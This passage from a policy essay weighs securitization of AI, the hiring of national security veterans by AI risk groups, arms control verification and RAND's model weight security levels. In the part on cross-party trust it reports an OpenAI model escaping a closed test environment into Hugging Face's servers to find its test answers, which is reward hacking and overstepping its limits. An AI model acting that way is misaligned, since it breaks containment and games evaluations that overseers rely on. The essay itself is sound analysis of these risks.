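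Some of the history in Deogin's own essay counts against this claim, though it sounds plausible. Edward Teller, who pushed for ever larger nuclear weapons and later helped spread false claims in Washington about Soviet capabilities, was a physicist. Danzig, who warned officials against trusting in technological superiority, had been Secretary of the Navy. A career in security may still make the national framing more likely on average. Testing this would require comparing what recruits and their colleagues wrote before and after the recruits arrived, and none of these critics has done so.

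### How far the history supports the argument

Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases overlap, since four are about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate. One is AI itself, which is unresolved and so cannot be evidence about how AI will turn out.

Scholars also disagree about which past attempts succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to make the world treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded. Deogin counts nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes. The answer depends largely on whether success means reducing a danger or removing it, and Sears's definition mentions both. If success requires removing the danger, humanity framing has almost no record of success to support Deogin's recommendation.

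The more serious problem is reverse causation. Governments may adopt a national framing because their interests already conflict, in which case changing the framing would achieve little. Charlie Harrison raised a version of this in a comment on Deogin's essay, suggesting that military and economic incentives might do as much as rhetoric to securitize AI, or more. Sears's own theory leaves room for it, because he thinks which account prevails depends partly on the stability of the balance of power, which predates any framing. Deogin also concedes that the national framing of AI may be easier to promote, since governments already thought of AI as a route to supremacy.

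Other scholars explain the same failures with little reference to framing. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that when a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent robust cooperation. These obstacles weaken with time, but by then societies have organized themselves around the technology. Rendall adds in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that people alive today get most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence and pass much of the risk to later generations. Uchaev and Kvartalnov think the system of sovereign states nudges leaders to regard such dangers as compatible with humanity's indefinite survival. If any of these explanations is right, a think tank's choice of words matters less than Deogin hopes.

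To show that framing has an effect of its own, Sears would need cases in which the interests were similar and the framing differed. In the atomic energy case the interests differed, because the US had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The missile gap is better evidence, because the Soviet lead did not exist and so the belief in it must have had some effect. But that belief was a mistake about the number of Soviet missiles, and a more accurate count would have calmed Americans without changing what they wanted to protect.

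Biological weapons are the hardest case for the theory, although Deogin lists them among the successes. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons program in 1969, three years before the great powers agreed on a ban, and he did so largely out of national interest. The US had nuclear weapons and got little military value from biological ones, while a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped poorer countries. Concern for humanity was part of the public case, but it prevailed when the US had little to lose.

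The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after signing it. Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty on superintelligence is that "breakout", a country suddenly racing ahead of its treaty partners, would be too easy. The earlier treaty is one of the few successes on Deogin's list, but it is also a good example of what Aschenbrenner fears.

Cold War governments also cooperated while each regarded the other as a mortal threat. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that the failure of the Baruch Plan, which would have taken the bomb out of national hands, did not prevent later agreements on nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, or the sharing of technology that made accidental launches less likely. The US accepted limits on nuclear testing in 1963, when it had several times as many warheads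 as the Soviet Union, so a country that is ahead can sometimes accept restraint. National security framing helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, the most ambitious proposal, but it was compatible with a good deal of narrower cooperation. For AI, that would suggest more pessimism about a global moratorium than about shared safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

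In his exchange with Deogin, Stephen Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation and that securitization often raises risks. But he argued that critics must also show that securitization is more dangerous, on balance, than pursuing cooperation that might collapse, which could bring its own dangers, such as the spread of the technology or a lasting authoritarian regime. Deogin admitted missing Aschenbrenner's paragraph on why treaties would be unstable, but replied that it assumes a particular theory of how states behave. If states mainly want security rather than dominance for its own sake, they may be more willing to settle into a stable agreement. Sears's cases do not show which theory is right.

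In a later paper, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Futerman and Corin Katzke instead argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, partly because a rival that was falling behind might attack and partly because spies might steal the model weights and erase the American lead. They write that recognizing the risk of war between great powers "does not mean the US must abandon its national interests". A veteran of the National Security Council could make this case without changing what they want to protect. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise describes national security and the security of humanity as distinct but often intertwined. Biological weapons fit that description better than they fit the view that one framing must replace the other.

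## The view that the alliance serves military and commercial interests

Critics inside the AI risk field want governments to take the danger to humanity more seriously, but those outside it often distrust that aim too. They argue that warnings about extinction and about China both end up helping AI companies that want contracts and fewer rules, and armed forces that want new technology quickly.

### Safety standards for military AI

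The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies' power, published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* in April 2025. The paper, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, compares how AI companies judge safety with how engineers have judged it since the first nuclear plants. It relies heavily on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that experts can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, but that society has to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr did this work during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and he thought Truman was right to use the bomb. Khlaaf and West take this as evidence that a race does not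 require lower standards.

They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that make it easier to put AI into military use. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a number. Engineers who give a protective system the highest standard rating, by contrast, claim that it will fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organization notices and responds, but AI companies use the term for prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

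Khlaaf and West want the military to keep its established standards, such as the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* from 2012. Under it, a program's staff list a system's hazards and rate each one by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, which gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Engineers then try to remove or reduce the hazard and check that the fix works, and a designated official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Staff also grade software by how much autonomy and authority it has.

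This procedure is poorly suited to language models. If analysts use one to translate intercepted phone calls, someone rating the hazard has to estimate how often it will mistranslate a phrase, perhaps in a dialect that was rare in its training data, in a way that gets the wrong person killed. Khlaaf and West think that established safety principles would rule out many AI systems for military use. Some people in the military doubt that the existing rules are adequate. A slide in DSIAC's 2024 defense webinar *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI.

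The standard is also less democratic than Khlaaf and West's argument requires. It defines acceptable risk as whatever "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further mitigation. They object that AI companies would decide how many deaths are tolerable, but the standard leaves that decision to a defense official, not the public. The official answers to an elected government, so their objection still holds, but it is weaker.

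According to Khlaaf and West, talk of an arms race and talk of existential risk lower standards in different ways. If the US must stay ahead of China, fielding AI quickly becomes a benefit in itself, which counts against any check that causes delay. Talk of existential risk shifts attention from whether present models work reliably in a particular job to what future models might do on their own. Companies then test for general abilities, and officials may take good scores as evidence that a model is fit for war. Khlaaf and West also think this use of the word "safety" made it easier for Vance to dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" in Paris. In the same passage he called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. The "self-fulfilling prophecy" of the subtitle is that unreliable AI would weaken the US military against China, which the race was supposed to prevent.

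The paper's best evidence that the Pentagon has changed its practice is Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate these models. The task force tested general capabilities. The department then created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation," which has disclosed little about how it will test systems. This is suggestive, but it does not show that any program set MIL-STD-882 aside because of an AI company's safety framework. The paper's most disturbing examples concern Israeli forces, who used AI in Gaza to translate intercepted calls and recommend targets. These examples are evidence that armies will use unreliable systems, but they do not show that AI safety research persuaded them to.

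Khlaaf and West blame "primarily industry labs", along with organizations focused on AI safety. AI Now Institute's summary quotes Khlaaf as saying that labs and technologists are putting life-or-death decisions in the hands of people "with little public accountability". The paper relies mainly on four articles for the arms race argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote one with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and gave an interview for another. Two think tank analysts wrote the third. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote the fourth. Hendrycks belongs to the AI risk field, but he and Schmidt are odd choices to support this charge, since they warn in a longer paper on the same subject that a race could tempt officials to risk losing control of AI.

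The paper also uses work from the field itself to support its claim that the race is exaggerated, including articles co-written by Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, and by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge. The evidence of commercial motive is firmer, and it concerns companies. The paper cites Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and OpenAI's with Anduril, both 2024 deals with defense contractors, though Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon.

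### Jacobin's charge against effective altruists

The socialist magazine Jacobin has accused named people in the AI risk field of stoking tensions with China. Its main target is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and whose largest funder is the foundation that started CSET. Jacob Davis first made the accusation in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) and extended it in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024). Longtermists are people who give great weight to the distant future. Davis argued that the Biden White House had an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, which used it to cast AI as a new arms race. His main evidence was the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China, which he thought CSET had carefully directed.

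In *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), Davis also complains that the advisers who bet on ever more computing power in chip policy were not held accountable. Investors who had made the same bet lost money within days when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power, but the advisers mostly kept their posts. Davis thinks the advisers lost the US an export market, raised tension with China and pushed Chinese firms to write more efficient software. He mentions Jack Corrigan, a CSET analyst who had argued against relying so heavily on computing power, but dismisses the argument as a late hedge.

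Some effective altruists conceded part of this. In the comments under *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a forum post about the first article, one reader agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and called the rise in tension "fairly concerning", but denied that the controls had damaged global supply chains. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether Davis was right to count Schmidt as a longtermist. Some commenters thought he just saw AI as a strategic technology that the US should develop first. Others replied that if people influenced by longtermism keep doing harm, it hardly matters whether they accept the label.

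Davis's evidence concerns the AI risk field. Jason Matheny, for example, came to CSET with a background in catastrophic risk. But the evidence fits poorly with the claim that the alliance serves commercial interests, because American chip firms lobbied hard against the controls and Nvidia called them "misguided", as Transformer reports. AI companies that compete with Chinese labs stood to gain, and Amodei has called for tighter controls. Still, the advisers Davis describes seem to have been acting more on a belief than on behalf of an industry.

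In a later Jacobin article, *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), Shahid Khan Naeem instead blames companies and investors. Silicon Valley disliked confrontation with China during Trump's first term because it feared losing a huge market. Naeem thinks it changed its mind once the rivalry offered "crucial insulation from democracy". He cites Mark Zuckerberg's argument in August 2026 that obstacles to new data centers threaten national security. He also presents Leopold Aschenbrenner as a cautionary tale. Aschenbrenner turned his essay on the race into a hedge fund worth $45 billion, which collapsed in July 2026 after a cheap Chinese model made AI shares fall sharply.

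Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety. Davis says that this money circulates within a small community and that much safety research also improves AI products. Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) raises a similar worry. These articles make a stronger case for a shared commercial interest than the articles about China do, but the interest is in the success of AI companies, and a race with China is only one way to promote that.

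### Regulation as a question of survival

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, focuses on how the race view affects lawmaking. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, published in August 2025, he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured an unbeatable lead. Legislators can normally make a testing or disclosure rule stricter or looser, and revise it later. Once officials describe the rule as a handicap against an enemy, the question becomes whether the nation will survive, and leniency looks like the only patriotic answer. In securitization theory, an emergency usually justifies special powers, but here it justifies leaving companies alone.

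Abiri's main evidence from industry is what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. He quotes these arguments and requests:

| Company | Security argument | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a "patchwork" of rules |
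| Google | Policy will decide the outcome of a "global AI competition" | A federal law overriding state laws on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | America must keep its "dominance" while China builds powerful systems | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and federal capacity to assess any powerful model |

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, in which the company used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Copyright has little to do with defense, so a commercial motive is the more likely explanation. Google and Anthropic both have ties to the AI risk field. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet nothing Abiri quotes from Google's submission concerns that danger. Anthropic asked for both faster deployment and government testing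 in its submission. None of this shows that national security recruits supplied the argument about China. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri also quotes, already included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, and CSET opened in 2019.

Abiri then accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. It would do so only if it produced a lasting lead, if regulation slowed companies appreciably, and if the security gained from being first outweighed the new dangers. He thinks all three assumptions fail, and his most concrete evidence is against the first. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the US had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But a chatbot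 leaderboard is a weak measure of military strength, and Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself. Abiri's reply to Aschenbrenner therefore depends less on whether a lead would last than on whether the security gained from being first would outweigh the new dangers.

Abiri sides with the AI risk field on existential risk. He cites Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and other work by AI risk researchers, and argues that racing makes companies more likely to release AGI that nobody can control. Khlaaf and West see existential risk as a speculative idea that helps companies escape proper standards, whereas Abiri considers it one of the best reasons to have them.

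### Did AI risk groups want less regulation?

Many people in the AI risk field spent these years asking for more regulation. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) called for strong oversight of the most advanced systems and transparent reporting by the companies that make them. AI risk groups also supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI risk field and the people who argued from the race with China were on opposite sides of the bill.

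Effective altruism has also drawn criticism from the right. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) accused it of a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Erwin, who works for the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, wrote that the movement's approach would leave "America weaker and China stronger".

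The AI risk field's record of asking for regulation is good evidence against blaming the field for the deregulation that Abiri describes. It does less to answer Khlaaf and West, because the rules that AI risk groups asked for rely heavily on capability tests and red-teaming. Khlaaf and West consider these a weak substitute for proper engineering checks, and making them compulsory would not answer that objection.

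This does little to answer Davis's charge, since someone can want strict rules at home and a hard line on China. RAND worked on both under Matheny. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" due the following week, when Biden signed his order on AI.

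## The case for recruiting national security professionals

Critics treat Matheny's remark about RAND's influence as an admission, but defenders of recruiting people with security careers would say he was describing a job done well. They have several arguments for such hiring. Some support hiring strategists, but at least one supports hiring only people with counterintelligence skills.

### Governments will treat AI as a security matter anyway

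This argument predates most of the hiring. In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, a discussion at an effective altruism conference, Leung and Baum (2018) debated whether people worried about AI should approach American defense and security agencies. Seth Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was in favor. He said people commonly fear that officials who hear AI could take over the world and kill everyone will focus on the power and overlook the danger. But he argued that silence would not keep the idea from officials, who had already heard it because it had been in the headlines for years. Most of them, he said, thought it unlikely or too distant to plan for.

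Baum therefore rarely mentioned superintelligence in those meetings. He talked about avoiding "harmful unintended consequences", a message that applies to autonomous weapons as much as to superintelligence. Nuclear planners were already receptive to it. The new American stealth bomber would be able to fly without a crew, but it was expected to carry one on nuclear missions in case something went wrong.

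Jade Leung, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted far more caution. She thought security agencies were better able to acquire the technology than people assumed. She also knew of no good precedent for such agencies absorbing a warning about long-term risk without looking for a military advantage in it. An audience member with friends at Washington think tanks said some officials were thoughtful and some were not. Leung doubted that outsiders could tell which were which, or that a message would stay intact as it passed up the hierarchy.

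Governments have since become very interested. The second Trump administration was initially cool toward AI safety, but Colin Kahl, interviewing Sasha Baker and Tarun Chhabra for the Freeman Spogli Institute in August 2026, noted that the administration had held back two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Chhabra said the government wanted to test models before release and have a say in who could use the most dangerous ones. Baker thought it needed many more people with the technical knowledge to do this. The best evidence for the argument is that officials are making these decisions whether or not anyone from the AI risk field advises them.

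Baum's experience is better evidence for talking to officials than for hiring former ones, because he had not come from government. He had studied nuclear weapons, learned the jargon and gone to Washington often enough to blend in. People who engage with officials also risk adopting their priorities. *Beyond Export Controls*, from the AI policy group ARI, announced a new national security portfolio and promised to engage senior leaders in the field. One reason it gave was that the Pentagon would struggle to use even the best AI tools without trained staff and quicker purchasing. That may be true, but it concerns fielding AI faster and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

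### Knowing how rivals make deals

Some defenders argue that the main criticism supports their case. If safety depends on an agreement between the US and China, they say, the field needs people who know how hostile governments reach agreements.

In 2025, a critic of the hiring acknowledged the need for it in an online discussion among effective altruists about where to donate. Someone had recommended the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety for its work on "the national security angle". The critic suspected that the phrase was a polite name for harming China to preserve American dominance, with perhaps some mild benefit to safety. The critic was also nervous about allying with security agencies because of their record, citing the lists of communists that American officials gave Indonesia's government during the mass killings of the 1960s. But the critic thought some rivalry was inevitable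 and that the field needed national security people to manage the American side of it, as "the people who know most about making treaties and deals between rivals". Because the critic distrusted the alliance, this concession carries more weight than a recruiter's endorsement.

Arms control specialists have since shown what this knowledge consists of. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) distinguish two kinds of verification that AI writers often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks inside countries that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Arms control treaties let governments check each other, through intrusive inspections or from a distance, as with the network of stations that detects nuclear tests. The first kind would suit a rule about what a company may do with its data centers, while a promise by Washington and Beijing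 to limit the training of new models would need the second, under a protocol agreed between the two states.

Panda and McKeon add that politics has held up nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI, however good the engineering is. They also warn against planning around the worst case, as American strategists did for decades with a Soviet first strike. Critics expect almost the opposite advice from people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons.

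Several similar efforts began in 2026. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states can write rules. The Arms Control Association, which published their article, describes a new initiative to bring together governments, AI companies, security experts and people concerned with human survival while they can still shape the technology. In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) introduced a project on AI and nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces had expired in February, and the project's organizers doubt that anyone can rebuild the old system with three major nuclear powers. They think agreements on AI's role in nuclear forces may be easier to reach, and plan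 to look for measures that Beijing and a range of political leaders in Washington might accept.

Some objections to this work come from people who don't oppose arms control. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, begins with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the gap between the American and Soviet positions came down to the number of on-site inspections a year. The two governments never agreed on it. Daley thinks that AI makes this problem worse. Suppose that the US and China had to declare every training run above a certain size. To show that it had hidden nothing, each would have to open its data centers to the other, which could expose valuable secrets. Limiting what inspectors saw would leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the deal would use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating,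 but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, rejects this approach entirely. NIPP (2026) claims that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a slowdown would help the country that is behind. NIPP also calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a type of weapon, since AI is a general-purpose technology. This second objection is harder to answer than the claim about China's motives, which is an assertion about intentions. Panda and McKeon would reply to that claim that verification exists because governments do not trust each other.

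Security experience does not commit anyone to a particular view of treaties. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Its recent examples of cooperation are a UN convention on cybercrime and an ocean treaty, though neither required a great power to give up a military advantage.

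The argument also fits the actual recruits poorly. Most of the specialists writing about verification work at universities and arms control organizations. The policy staff at AI companies come mainly from work on strategy and technology competition, and Chhabra's best-known work in government was on export controls. Of the early think tank hires, Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on arms control at the Pentagon, came closest to what the argument calls for. The argument is a good reason to recruit people the AI risk field has seldom hired.

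### Trust across party lines

Defenders of hiring former officials also say they can keep talking to government when power changes hands. Open Philanthropy had a similar benefit in mind in 2019 when it asked defense and intelligence leaders what they thought of Matheny. Baker, who held senior posts under Biden, told Kahl that she had been at OpenAI for about two years under two presidents and was "having a lot of the same conversations" with officials. She attributes this to both parties' concern about cyberattacks and about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic is counting on the same advantage with its advisory council, whose members include officials from both Democratic and Republican administrations.

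Baker is describing her own job, so her account is weak evidence that the trust is real. Anthropic is a counterexample, since President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology even though it had Chhabra and a council full of veterans. Well-known service can even be a handicap if it was for the other party.

Another objection is that officials may be trusting a narrower message. Baum left superintelligence out of his meetings because officials would dismiss it, and then perhaps dismiss him. Baker says that national security risk is "really a lot of what we mean when we say safety", though not everything. Anyone who spends years describing safety to officials in those terms may later struggle to explain why a model that no enemy controls could also be dangerous.

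The interview suggests that this can be done. When Kahl asked about risks, Baker described how an OpenAI model had broken out of a closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Chhabra said government officials were asking him how to make sure AI agents behave as a professional intelligence or defense officer would. Both treated loss of control as a problem a security official would recognize. Neither mentioned extinction, although Chhabra's recommendations to listeners included *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

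### Protecting model weights from spies

The most concrete evidence supports the claim that AI companies need people who understand espionage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), without the developer's restrictions. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked when the report was published.

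The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It divided attackers into five classes by their resources and set a security level to match each one:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
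| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; occasional integrity tests of staff; four layers |
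| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL3, a company's security team needs direct experience with state-backed or similarly persistent hackers, and at SL4 its testing needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Few people learn to resist a foreign intelligence service without having worked for or against one, so the framework comes close to requiring companies to hire national security veterans. By 2026 others had drafted the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, meant for AI data centers that must also stay productive and easy to update.

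Several incidents in the autumn of 2026 made the threat more concrete. In October the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of bugging an executive conference room. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can see.

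Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that foreign states might pressure its staff.

AI companies were already hiring for counterintelligence work. Workforce data from Revelio Labs, cited by Ma, show that Anthropic hired nine people for it in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm said that demand for experienced people exceeded supply.

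The hiring has not yet solved the companies' security problem. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from December that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, which is not designed to keep out a state like China. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defenses were not enough against sophisticated insiders and advanced government-backed hackers. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

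Rosen's explanation weakens the case for simply hiring more veterans. Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. If so, AI companies are short of willingness as well as skill, and a former intelligence officer on staff cannot make that choice for the chief executive. RAND's interviewees were already divided over security measures in 2024. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and culture.

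Research ideas, like model weights, are worth stealing, and an employee could give some of them away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas and concludes that software defenses cannot be enough. Its top two security levels could restrict travel, remote work and communication and require intensive vetting, which many researchers would find intolerable.

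Chinese companies can also narrow the American lead without spies, by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chhabra estimates that the lead is six to nine months and would be closer to 18 without distillation. He works for one of the American companies and has reason to stress this, but if he is even roughly right, China has gained more from distillation than from any known theft. Counterintelligence officers are also trained to watch people, but the intruder in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's own model.

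Some people objected to guarding model weights at all. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained about policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium". He was recommending a Stanford brief that had found little evidence of extra danger from open models. His position was reasonable at the time, but it is much harder to hold for the strongest models now that, as Mehta notes, US officials say OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards.

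### Planning for a crisis

The last argument is about working habits. In the forum post *High Impact Defense*, a British lieutenant who moved into AI security describes what military people offer. The lieutenant writes that officers have to act on incomplete and ambiguous information, because "analysis paralysis would cripple a warfighting effort", and that they face severe consequences for reckless decisions. The lieutenant claims only that officers stay practical when things change quickly, not that they decide better than other people. Several people had told the lieutenant that parts of the effective altruism movement lack leadership. Baum made a related point in 2018, when he said that people who work on nuclear weapons are used to thinking about very unlikely and very bad events.

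The same habits appear in plans for AI emergencies. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report, lists seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years, including an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure and a military system failure that causes unintended escalation. It then covers which experts the government would need and how quickly it could hire them. Hiring usually takes months, and days would matter in a crisis, so the report recommends measures such as faster security clearances and better recruiters. Recognizing that hiring would be the bottleneck takes some familiarity with how agencies work. Cara Labrador, who worked on the report, came from Beacon Global Strategies, which advises technology companies on national security, so she has experience close to government, though not necessarily in it.

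The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) uses a planning method in which people assume that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions led to it. It traces how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan, credits "decades of national security expertise" for its proposals. The government would sort AI models into hazard levels, as it does nuclear facilities, and require different safeguards at each level. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Examiners would work inside AI companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories to monitor production. The plan contradicts the claim that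 security people bring only urgency and secrecy, since it calls for more scrutiny of AI companies.

But much of this expertise also exists outside national security. The plan's other models are bank supervision and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels, so a nuclear safety inspector or a bank examiner might know more about making it work than a former intelligence officer. The AI risk field also did not need veterans to start planning for crises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team that wrote *AI 2027* and used war games to prepare it. Chhabra, who has worked inside government, says that *AI 2027* captures how a government would think about some of the risks.

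The lieutenant acknowledges that jobs in the field attract a huge number of applicants, and that military work is so different from most of these jobs that a veteran is unlikely to look like the safest choice. The lieutenant also notes that much of the military knowledge researchers would find useful is secret. A commenter who liked the project replied that effective altruism had not been good at recruiting career veterans and suggested looking for officers early or midway through their careers, before they became generals.

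## The view that how the threat is framed matters more than who is hired

A third position puts more weight on what people argue about AI policy than on whether they come from security careers, which critics and defenders of the hiring both consider very important. It draws on Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks. They share the worry of Gideon Futerman (Deogin), taken from Sears, that rivalry between great powers can crowd out the protection of humanity. But they conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whether a speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity than on how the speaker describes the danger and which measures follow.

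Their article does not discuss hiring, so applying its argument to recruits is an inference. If the framing of the threat matters most, a former intelligence officer who treats AI-designed viruses as a hazard that ordinary rules can reduce should do less harm than a civilian such as Aschenbrenner, who treats China as an enemy to beat.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take their categories from climate policy research, where scholars had noticed that governments often treat a problem as a security matter without declaring an emergency.

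| Kind of language | What the speaker describes | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | Direct harm to something that must survive, usually from a named enemy, with little time left | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or unconstrained action |
| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy | Precaution, safety margins and steady regulation |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that government can manage | Trade-offs against other goods |

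Suppose officials learn that AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. An official using threat language would name a terrorist group or a hostile state, warn that time is short and ask for emergency powers. An official using risk language would say that such help is becoming easier for anyone to get, and propose testing models before release and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

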